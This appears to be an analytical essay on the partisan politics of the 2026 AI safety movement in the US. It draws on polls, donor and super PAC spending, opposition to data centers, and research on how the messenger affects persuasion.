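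Transformer also argues that anger without an outlet can turn violent. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI. On social media, many people with no apparent connection to AI safety cheered the attack. The article points out that decades of climate campaigning, often in apocalyptic terms, did not lead to a wave of attacks on oil executives, and suggests that organizing gives people an alternative to violence.

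That is plausible, but the Altman case is poor evidence for it. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum, so he had already found an organized, nonviolent group. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation, but opponents could still use the messages to tie him to the whole cause. Radicals are most likely to hurt moderates when opponents can make that kind of link.

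### A movement that depends on one party

In *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas found that Democrats stopped protesting against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan when their party won elections, even though the wars went on. They had surveyed 5,398 demonstrators at American protests between 2007 and 2009 and interviewed the movement's leaders. This differs from the usual fear that a movement will turn the other party against its cause.

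Democrats made up as much as 54% of the crowds at antiwar protests in George W. Bush's last two years as president, according to Reason's *Peace Nixed*. *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011) reports that their share was 37% in January 2009, when Barack Obama took office, and 19% that November, even though Obama kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan. The Democrats who most disliked Republicans had been especially likely to attend, which suggests that many were protesting against Bush as much as the wars. After Democrats left, the largest antiwar coalition collapsed and the remaining groups became more radical.

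The surveys don't show how much of the decline in attendance was due to Democrats leaving. If everyone else had kept coming, the fall in Democrats' share of the crowd from 54% to 19% would have cut attendance by about 43%. Any larger drop would mean that other people stopped coming too.

A movement with close ties to a party can still succeed. In *Party in the Street* (2015), Heaney and Rojas compared the antiwar movement with the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street, a left-wing protest against inequality. The Tea Party had the closest ties to a party and, as Good Authority notes, arguably the most success. But it succeeded by changing the Republican Party from within, which makes it a poor model for a cause that needs votes from both parties in the Senate.

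An AI safety movement that grew mainly out of hostility to Trump and the technology executives around him could shrink as the antiwar movement did. If a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, many of its members might leave before the new administration had regulated AI.

### Opposition to data centers

The campaign against data centers is the closest thing to a real test of how popular mobilization affects opinion on AI. Local groups led much of it, and opposition spread quickly. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that the share of Americans who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to half in October 2026.

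Democrats oppose data centers more than Republicans do, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The table compares surveys by Change Research (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center with a July Politico poll. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reported the Politico results by presidential vote.

| Survey, 2026 | Democrats opposed to a local data center | Republicans opposed | Partisan gap |
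|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, April | 73–76% | 53–55% | About 20 points |
| Politico, July | 53% of Harris voters | 33% of Trump voters | 20 points |
| Annenberg, after the spring | 69% | 54% | 15 points |

Republican opposition to data centers has grown a lot. In December 2025, Change Research found that 47% of Republican-leaning voters supported a local data center, but by April more than half of Republicans opposed one. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll, told Pluribus News that data centers "don't have a partisan friend". But *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that attitudes had become more negative and more polarized over six months. Both can be right, because opposition rose in both parties but faster among Democrats.

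So protests about AI can widen the gap between the parties a little while winning over a large part of each. Rising electricity bills also influenced opinion, as did candidates who had begun to campaign on the issue.

On August 31, Trump attacked the protesters, writing that communities refused data centers only because they wanted to be "backwards and poor", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay 'backwards and poor'* (2026). Other Republicans treated data centers as a political liability. Tom Tiffany, the party's candidate for governor of Wisconsin, had released an advertisement calling his rival "Data Center David Crowley". In Ohio, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee described data centers as an anchor around the neck of its own senator, Jon Husted. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had made the issue central to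 his campaign.

In October, national opposition reached its highest level in Politico's polling despite Trump's attack. A CNBC poll that month found that even among supporters of his MAGA movement, 40% opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29% supported one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Trump may still have slowed the growth of opposition among his supporters, which a national total might not show.

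Voters then decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3 and favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for stricter review of large developments.

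Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, which Trump has won three times, so Democrats are unlikely to have carried all of them alone. But local results don't show how members of each party voted. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project, so the 40 out of 41 result doesn't measure national opinion.

The results provide even less evidence about AI safety. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) describes voters' worries about water, electricity, noise and land. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) emphasizes utility costs and pollution. Some protesters fear AI itself, according to Spotlight PA, but none of the measures required a company to test a model. A developer that loses a vote in one town can also look for a site in another.

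In CNBC's poll, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and only 27% preferred a pause. Many people who would fight a data center near their homes would therefore oppose the same campaign if it asked them to help stop the AI race.

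## How donors and spokespeople mark a cause as partisan

Few senators can judge for themselves whether an AI model might escape human control, and hardly any voters can. It is much easier to find out who is paying for a warning about AI, or to see who is delivering it. People can then fall back on what they already think of that person's side. The inference goes roughly like this:

1. Someone hears a claim that they can't check.
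2. They ask why this donor or speaker would want them to believe it.
3. If they suspect a motive such as profit or party advantage, they discount the claim.
4. If the cause's best-known donors and speakers all seem to share that motive, they discount the whole cause.

Judging a warning by its source can be sensible. Suppose a Republican senator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous, and an expert warns her that it is. If she believes he would warn her about 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, her estimate should rise to 80%. If she believes his donors want regulation whatever the facts, so that he would warn her about 80% of dangerous and safe models alike, her estimate should stay at 50%. By the same logic, a warning should be more persuasive from someone with a reason to keep quiet, such as a Republican who usually sides with business.

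### Officials see the donors, voters see the faces

Officials need to know who might spend against them at the next election, and their staff can look up donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission. Most voters never read these filings, but they do see candidates in advertisements and guests on podcasts.

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the midterms. An ad in Utah praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". An ad in Texas called Chris Gober, a Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Viewers could not tell from either slogan that the funders had a stake in AI policy. The filings can also be hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the industry's main political network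 sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Voters learn about a candidate's donors when an opponent campaigns on them. AI groups spent millions to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and her Democratic rival, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites an ad saying that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". Andrews won a seat that Republicans normally hold easily. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so the nickname may have made little difference to the result, but it made the funding known to people who would never have looked it up.

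Money can also affect officials without changing voters' minds. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating because he feared a rich and ruthless industry group would frighten politicians into silence about AI (*AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026).

### Where the money came from

Most of the election money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but the nonprofits that often work with them usually don't have to.

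AI safety also has older funders, many of them in effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of these followers regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The largest funder with roots in the movement is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has also given tens of millions of dollars to help Democrats win elections. Curi notes that Coefficient Giving has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

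Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and invested in Anthropic, is another large donor. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, lists grants he made on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund: over $2.5 million to the AI Futures Project since 2024, $2 million to the AI Policy Institute, and $516,000 in 2025 to Encode, the youth organization that Leicht praised as a model of a narrow group.

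Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). The company barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026), but the donations could still free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

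Leading the Future, on the other side, wants light national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of the same size, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The table draws on Gage and Curi.

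| Network | Main donors | Position on AI | Parties in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light national rules | Supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for leading developers | Supported candidates of both parties through separate funds |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, teachers' unions | Make the industry's money toxic | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat in the general election |
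| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Rules on AI and data centers | Opposed six Republicans |

Estimates of super PAC spending vary because reporters sort the groups differently and stopped counting on different dates. Gage estimates that industry-friendly super PACs spent $27.9 million and those that favor regulation spent $44.4 million. So the organizer Alex McCoy's view that AI safety can't match the industry's money looks wrong for these races. But the figures leave out lobbying, and Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent.

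The industry spent more on Republicans than on Democrats. Rouhandeh found in late October that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Rouhandeh's count must leave out some of the skeptics' spending, because it shows them spending $11 million to support all their candidates, while Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores alone.

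Bores, the New York legislator with an AI safety bill, ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The most expensive fight over AI in 2026 was between Democrats and couldn't have given either party an extra seat.

In the general election, Public First tried to gain allies in both parties but had little success with Republicans. Gage names four Democrats it supported, who all won, and five Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so these results are weak evidence about whether AI money helps a candidate. Still, the network has fewer Republican allies in Congress than it tried to elect. One Florida race also reversed the usual alignment, with the industry network supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz,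 and Public First supporting his Republican opponent.

### The charge that donors want to help Democrats

Conservative critics see the safety donors as part of the Democratic Party's fundraising operation. *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems*, a New York Post column (Moynihan, 2026), cites an analysis by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, which found that 99.8% of political donations from Anthropic's board, founders and employees had gone to Democrats. Moynihan predicts that the company's stock market listing will send Democrats far more money, because its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, potentially more than $100 billion.

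Some advocates have strengthened the critics' case. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion about AI and that Democrats should step into that space "boldly". A veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) questions the independence of organizations that warn about AI because Anthropic's allies support them. A Republican official who reads this could reasonably conclude that the people warning about AI want her party to lose.

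However, the 99.8% figure can't cover all of the company's political giving in 2026. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, found that Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. For that gift to fit within the remaining 0.2%, Anthropic's people would have had to donate at least $125 million in total, far more than the $48 million that Curi reports for all AI safety groups and individual donors combined. The analysis behind the 99.8% figure may have covered an earlier period or left out super PACs. Shultz doubts Brown's motives, though, because his few earlier donations had not gone to Republican candidates and the change came while Anthropic was trying to win over the Trump administration.

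Donors also told Curi that party loyalty was not their main motive. Eliosoff has given to members of both parties who seem willing to take AI risks seriously. Some Democrats have complained that Guardrails Alliance also attacks Democrats and could help elect Republicans who are less likely to regulate. Some on the American left also criticize effective altruists. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) judged the movement's excesses far worse than the pessimism about AI for which Trump had attacked it.

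The critics are right that more of the attack money targeted Republicans, and they are right about the politics of some prominent donors. Their inference that AI safety is a pretext is weaker. By autumn 2026 the White House had sided with the industry, so donors who cared only about AI regulation would also have had more reason to oppose Republicans. An official who sees only the spending can't tell these donors from committed Democrats, so the imbalance can damage the cause even if the donors have no partisan motive.

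### The charge that Anthropic wants to write its own rules

The other accusation is regulatory capture, in which a company or industry gets the government to regulate in its favor. Suppose a law required every AI developer to pay $5 million for a yearly audit. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 10% for a startup that earns $50 million. The large company could support the law as a safety measure and benefit from having fewer competitors.

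A Daily Wire commentator makes this case about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post on X drew more than 150 million views. The commentator argues that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and had an incentive to cause a panic that would lead to regulation. His main evidence is that officers of three AI policy groups shared the post within 15 minutes, and that all three groups had links to Tallinn's grants. He also cites a count in which only three of the 22 governors and members of Congress who responded with calls for regulation were Republicans.

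This is weak evidence of a plot. People who work on AI risk would likely share a striking warning quickly, and one donor may fund several groups because they already agree with him. Coxon denied on Fox News that he had coordinated with anyone. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and he raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would have hurt Anthropic's business. The commentator himself points out that it would be odd for a company to frighten the public just before selling shares.

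The capture argument also faces broader objections. California's vetoed safety bill and the later one in Illinois applied only to developers of large models, so most startups would have been exempt from the audits. OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against strict rules, though he should have welcomed them if they simply protected the biggest companies. A critic can answer that the rules might suit Anthropic better than OpenAI if Anthropic had already adopted the required practices. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in startups, which gives them a financial reason to see all such rules as capture.

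Watchdogs on the other side of politics distrust both Anthropic and OpenAI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, and treats both companies as businesses with an interest in how the government regulates them. That seems a fair starting point, but a company may profit from a rule that also protects the public, so its interest can't settle whether the rule is good. An official who suspects regulatory capture could ask whether small developers would be exempt, whether Anthropic would face costs it doesn't already bear, and whether independent experts want the same rule.

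*Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration cast effective altruists as villains in September 2026. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), critics call this a distraction from growing public concern about AI. At least one conservative who is suspicious of the donors, a commentator at The Daily Wire, still thinks the warnings about AI deserve serious attention and opposes leaving AI companies without any rules.

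### How much the messenger matters

In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, published *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone 2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans with large samples in six states and a separate national one. Respondents read statements about AI by five well-known people in random order. People could easily mistake the survey for a test of messengers.

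| Author of the statement | Main claim | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI harms working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The US should cut red tape and build the most AI infrastructure | 35% |
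| Marc Andreessen, investor | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Disagreement was 18% for Altman's statement, 21% for Sacks's and 31% for Andreessen's. But Toscano and Stone removed the names, so the results show which words people liked, not whom they trusted. The Pope's statement was also the easiest to accept, since few people oppose moral discernment. To measure the effect of his name, the researchers would have had to show one group the statement with his name and another group the same statement without it. They also didn't report the answers by party.

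Another part of the survey comes closer to testing the effect of a messenger. Toscano and Stone randomly told each person that either a Democratic or a Republican candidate held a certain position on AI, then asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-leaning voters reacted badly to Republican candidates who supported preemption, while Republican voters in Democratic-leaning states responded favorably to them. People are poor at predicting their own votes, and the institute had campaigned against preemption, but the result in the Trump states counts against the idea that voters will accept any policy from their own side.

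For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet and described AI as either good or bad for the environment. Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5.

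Favorable texts raised the rating by 20.4 points when they came from a scientist and 20.7 when they came from the news. Unfavorable texts lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI, and with so many comparisons that could be chance. Unfavorable texts also raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points on a similar scale, so what the texts said affected people's policy views even though the source hardly did.

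This is weak evidence about partisan messengers because neither source belonged to a party. The two sources were also much alike, since the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings. The result suggests that advocates gain little by replacing a professor with a reporter.

The best evidence for that comes from climate change. In *Correcting Misinformation About Climate Change* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs showed people misleading claims about climate science, followed by corrections from Republicans, Democrats or nonpartisan scientists. Corrections from Republicans were the most persuasive, especially among Republican respondents. This fits the example of the senator, since a Republican gains nothing with his own party by defending climate science. The corrections narrowed the partisan gap over the scientific consensus but didn't close it.

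Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tried something similar outside the laboratory in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change Through Targeted Advertising* (2021). For a month they showed Republicans in two competitive congressional districts online videos by speakers whom conservatives might trust, including a retired Air Force general and an evangelical climate scientist. Surveys of 1,600 people found that the campaign raised Republicans' acceptance that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans by several percentage points. The study compared people in areas with and without the advertising, so it shows that the campaign as a whole worked, but not whether the same arguments would have worked as well from liberal speakers.

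Climate was also already a partisan issue when these researchers ran their studies, so a Republican who accepted climate science was surprising. Because Republican politicians now openly disagree about AI, a Republican who calls for safety rules is less surprising and may change fewer minds. If the party united against regulation, such speakers could become more persuasive but much harder to find.

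### Conservative and religious advocates

AI safety already has conservative allies. Woolf interviewed several who opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher, wrote an open letter against it because it would have undone new protections for children, though she still wanted Texas to regulate lightly. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about both present harms and existential threats.

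Steinhauser says some of the resistance comes from the evangelical belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, calls the effort to create something greater than the human mind "blasphemous". This is a more radical objection than most safety researchers would make. They mainly want proof that such a system would be safe, but no test would satisfy someone who thinks building it is a sin.

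Other religious advocates ask for much less. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers urged the White House to be cautious but said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who signed their letter, told Woolf he worried about AI replacing critical thought, and that he lets trainee pastors use AI for an outline but not a sermon.

Hawley connects these concerns to AI safety's core demands better than most. A National Review article excerpted in Point of View's *AI Threat to Children* describes his investigation of Meta's chatbots and his hearing on children's mental health. He has also joined Democrats in proposing a program in the Department of Energy to evaluate AI risks. The National Review article also quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who thinks chatbots that pose as friends, therapists or priests attack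 people's social nature.

These advocates agree that AI companies have too much freedom, but most talk about children, work and human dignity. A safety group that cites them all as supporters of government approval for new models would be exaggerating. Their independence is also valuable, because if Republican officials learned that a safety donor had paid for a minister's campaign, they would have reason to treat the minister as another of the donor's employees.

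### Pairing messengers and building separate organizations

A Democrat and a Republican can appear together to give conservative voters a reason to listen and make it harder for either party to claim that the idea belongs to the other. This may do more to prevent opposition than to gain support. Ma and Miles found that support from both parties had no clear effect on opinion about a trade agreement, while hostile cues reduced support. Pairing can also backfire if news programs cut the Republican and show only a famous Democrat.

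A good experiment would have people hear the same case for testing AI models from a Republican, a Democrat, both together or nobody in particular. Researchers could then see whether the pair persuaded each audience more than the single speaker that audience trusted most. If not, advocates would do better to send different speakers to different places.

That is closer to the second remedy, in which separate organizations speak to the left and the right. Both large AI networks used a version of it in 2026. Public First used Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans, while Leading the Future used Think Big and American Mission. Each fund could choose candidates and language that suited its party.

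However, both halves of each network shared the same donors, and officials can look that up. A Republican senator who distrusts Anthropic therefore has no reason to trust Defending Our Values more than Jobs and Democracy. A reporter could also compare the ads Koltai found, which include praise for fighting MAGA and praise for a "MAGA warrior." That can make the donors who paid for both look insincere and lead to accusations of astroturfing.

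Separate organizations are more convincing if they have separate funding and can disagree. A conservative group could raise money from churches or Republican business owners, oppose parts of a bill that its liberal counterpart likes, and still support mandatory testing. The Institute for Family Studies had its own audience and its own reasons to oppose preemption. The movement would have less control over an independent group, which might support limits on chatbots but reject a new federal agency, or decide that the testing bill isn't worth a fight with a Republican president.

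A conservative speaker can help with voters who know nothing about the donors. But Republican officials will look at the donor filings regardless of who is speaking, so with them AI safety would probably gain more from a few conservative donors who have no stake in Anthropic than from another Republican in an advertisement.

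## How far American opinion on AI is divided by party

In 2026 majorities of both parties told pollsters they wanted more regulation of AI. Supporters of a mass movement can cite this as evidence that the issue would stay bipartisan if it got more publicity. The parties are much closer on AI than on climate change, but their agreement has not been stable. Democrats went from being less worried than Republicans in 2023 to more worried by 2026.

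### Concern and regulation

The size of the partisan gap depends on what pollsters ask. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* covers 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has results from October, and Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation.

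AP-NORC (2026) gives margins of error of 4.3 points for its 1,066 Democrats and 4.7 for its 669 Republicans, so the margin on the gap between them is about 6 points. A difference of a few points between two rows of this table therefore means little.

| Subject | View | Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
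| Regulation in general | The government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Regulation in general | There should be more | Navigator Research, October | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| A specific rule | The government should review the most advanced models before wide release | AI Policy Institute, in Miami Herald | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Competition with China | It is extremely or very important that the US leads in AI | Pew Research Center, June | 34% | 54% | −20 |
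| Trust in leaders | Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Other questions about concern showed similar gaps between the parties. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. The gap was smaller in Annenberg's survey, where 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years.

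Republicans and Democrats hardly differ on the poll question most closely related to losing control of AI. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. This agreement is encouraging, but it was easy to agree because respondents didn't have to accept a tradeoff or a particular rule.

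The partisan gap was 24 points in Annenberg's survey and 13 in Navigator's, although both asked about regulation in general. Most of the difference came from Republicans, who were more likely to tell Navigator they wanted more regulation than to tell Annenberg the government had done too little. Some may have been reluctant to criticize a government led by a Republican president. The surveys were also more than six months apart, and support was rising. In Navigator's polling, overall support rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66%.

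Few of the Republicans who disagreed with Annenberg's statement were hostile to regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 39% of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount, and only 7% thought it had done too much, compared with 9% of Democrats. Among Republican voters, advocates of stronger rules therefore face more people who are satisfied with what the government has done than people who think it has gone too far. Trump could keep the satisfied voters satisfied by telling them that nothing more is necessary.

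The small gap on government review is surprising, because state legislators from the two parties differed by about 30 points over formal regulation and government capacity. The poll's wording may explain it, since a "formal review process" could mean anything from reading a company's paperwork to blocking a release. A Republican who accepts a review of paperwork might object to letting the government block a release.

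The size of the partisan gap may also depend on who runs the poll. The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group, and Navigator is a progressive project that also publishes political messaging advice. *Trump and AI*, a September poll of 1,007 likely voters with no named sponsor, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. On concern and regulation, the gaps in these three polls ranged from 7 to 13 points, while those in polls from AP-NORC, YouGov and Annenberg ranged from 12 to 24. Advocates may choose wording that few people could reject, but the questions differ too much to be sure.

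### Staying ahead of China

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. That argument appeals to a concern that more Republicans than Democrats already hold, as Pew's 20-point gap shows.

Voters' willingness to risk the American lead in AI depends on how plainly pollsters say that caution could mean losing it. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. Majorities of every group agreed, though Republicans favored rapid development more than Democrats did. But the pollsters described careful development as a way to manage risks, without saying that the country would fall behind.

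In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, which works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans supported that position than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities in every party group had favored stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. Republican support may have weakened over the year, or Republicans may worry more about losing to China than about American companies becoming less competitive.

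Politico asked in September 2026 about slowing down AI development, and the answers were less favorable. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split over whether to reduce that danger by slowing down if it meant the US might fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. If a movement demanded a pause, Republican leaders could object that it would put that lead at risk, an argument many of their voters already accept. A movement for safety tests could partly avoid this objection if the tests didn't delay releases for long.

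### Which party voters trust

In September 2026, two polls seemed to disagree about which party voters preferred on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters.

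The Republican lead is too small to mean much. In a poll of about 1,000 people, the margin of error on the lead is nearly 6 points, so chance could turn a 3-point Democratic lead into a 2-point Republican one. Rasmussen's free summary doesn't give the size of the Democrats' advantage, which may also have been small. Its interviews came just after Trump had attacked AI "doomers" online, which may have reduced trust in his party somewhat.

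The results also depend on which answers pollsters allow. In an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51% chose Democrats and 46% chose Republicans. When AP-NORC let people reject both parties, 39% did so, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party in the Fox poll, but only about half did in AP-NORC's, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

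These polls most likely show a near tie, perhaps with a slight Democratic lead, and a large group that trusts neither party. The results differ widely by age. Rothschild reports that Democrats led by 32 points among voters under 30 but trailed by 15 among those aged 45 to 64.

AI was a relative weakness for Democrats, who led by 7 points on the economy, 7 on immigration and 10 on the deficit in the New York Times/Siena poll. Trump's unpopularity on AI had not made it a Democratic issue. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling it. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57% thought he had handled it poorly, up 7 points since March.

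The partisan gap is much wider when pollsters attach leaders' names to the issue. The same Annenberg respondents who differed by 24 points over whether the government had done too little differed by 65 over whether Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump. Annenberg emphasizes that this was the smallest gap among the eight issues it tested, but its full results put the gap on prescription drug costs at 66 points and the other six at 74 to 79. AI also had the largest share of respondents who expected no difference between Harris and Trump, at 24%, compared with 19% for drug costs. AI was therefore somewhat less partisan than most of the issues, but the great majority of partisans still sided with their own party's candidate.

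### The parties have traded places

Pew Research Center has asked several questions about AI more than once. The table combines figures from Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

| View | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
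| | 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |

These changes don't show up in national totals. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found that 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited in both 2023 and 2026. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported in January 2026 that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023. By 2026, however, 57% of MAGA supporters were confident in it.

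When Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about AI. Tech Brew (2025) listed other surveys from that year that found similar agreement. This agreement may have been temporary, because Democratic concern had risen steadily from 31% in 2021, while Republican concern had fallen since 2023.

Navigator's October 2026 survey also let people choose between worry, hope and an equal mixture, and 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful. That 12-point gap is what one might expect if the parties had kept moving in the same directions after 2025, but the two pollsters used different wording, so comparing their results can't establish a trend.

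The change of president probably explains much of the shift in confidence in government, because people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 56% of Democrats already had little or no trust, compared with 38% of Republicans. More Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively than trusted the United States.

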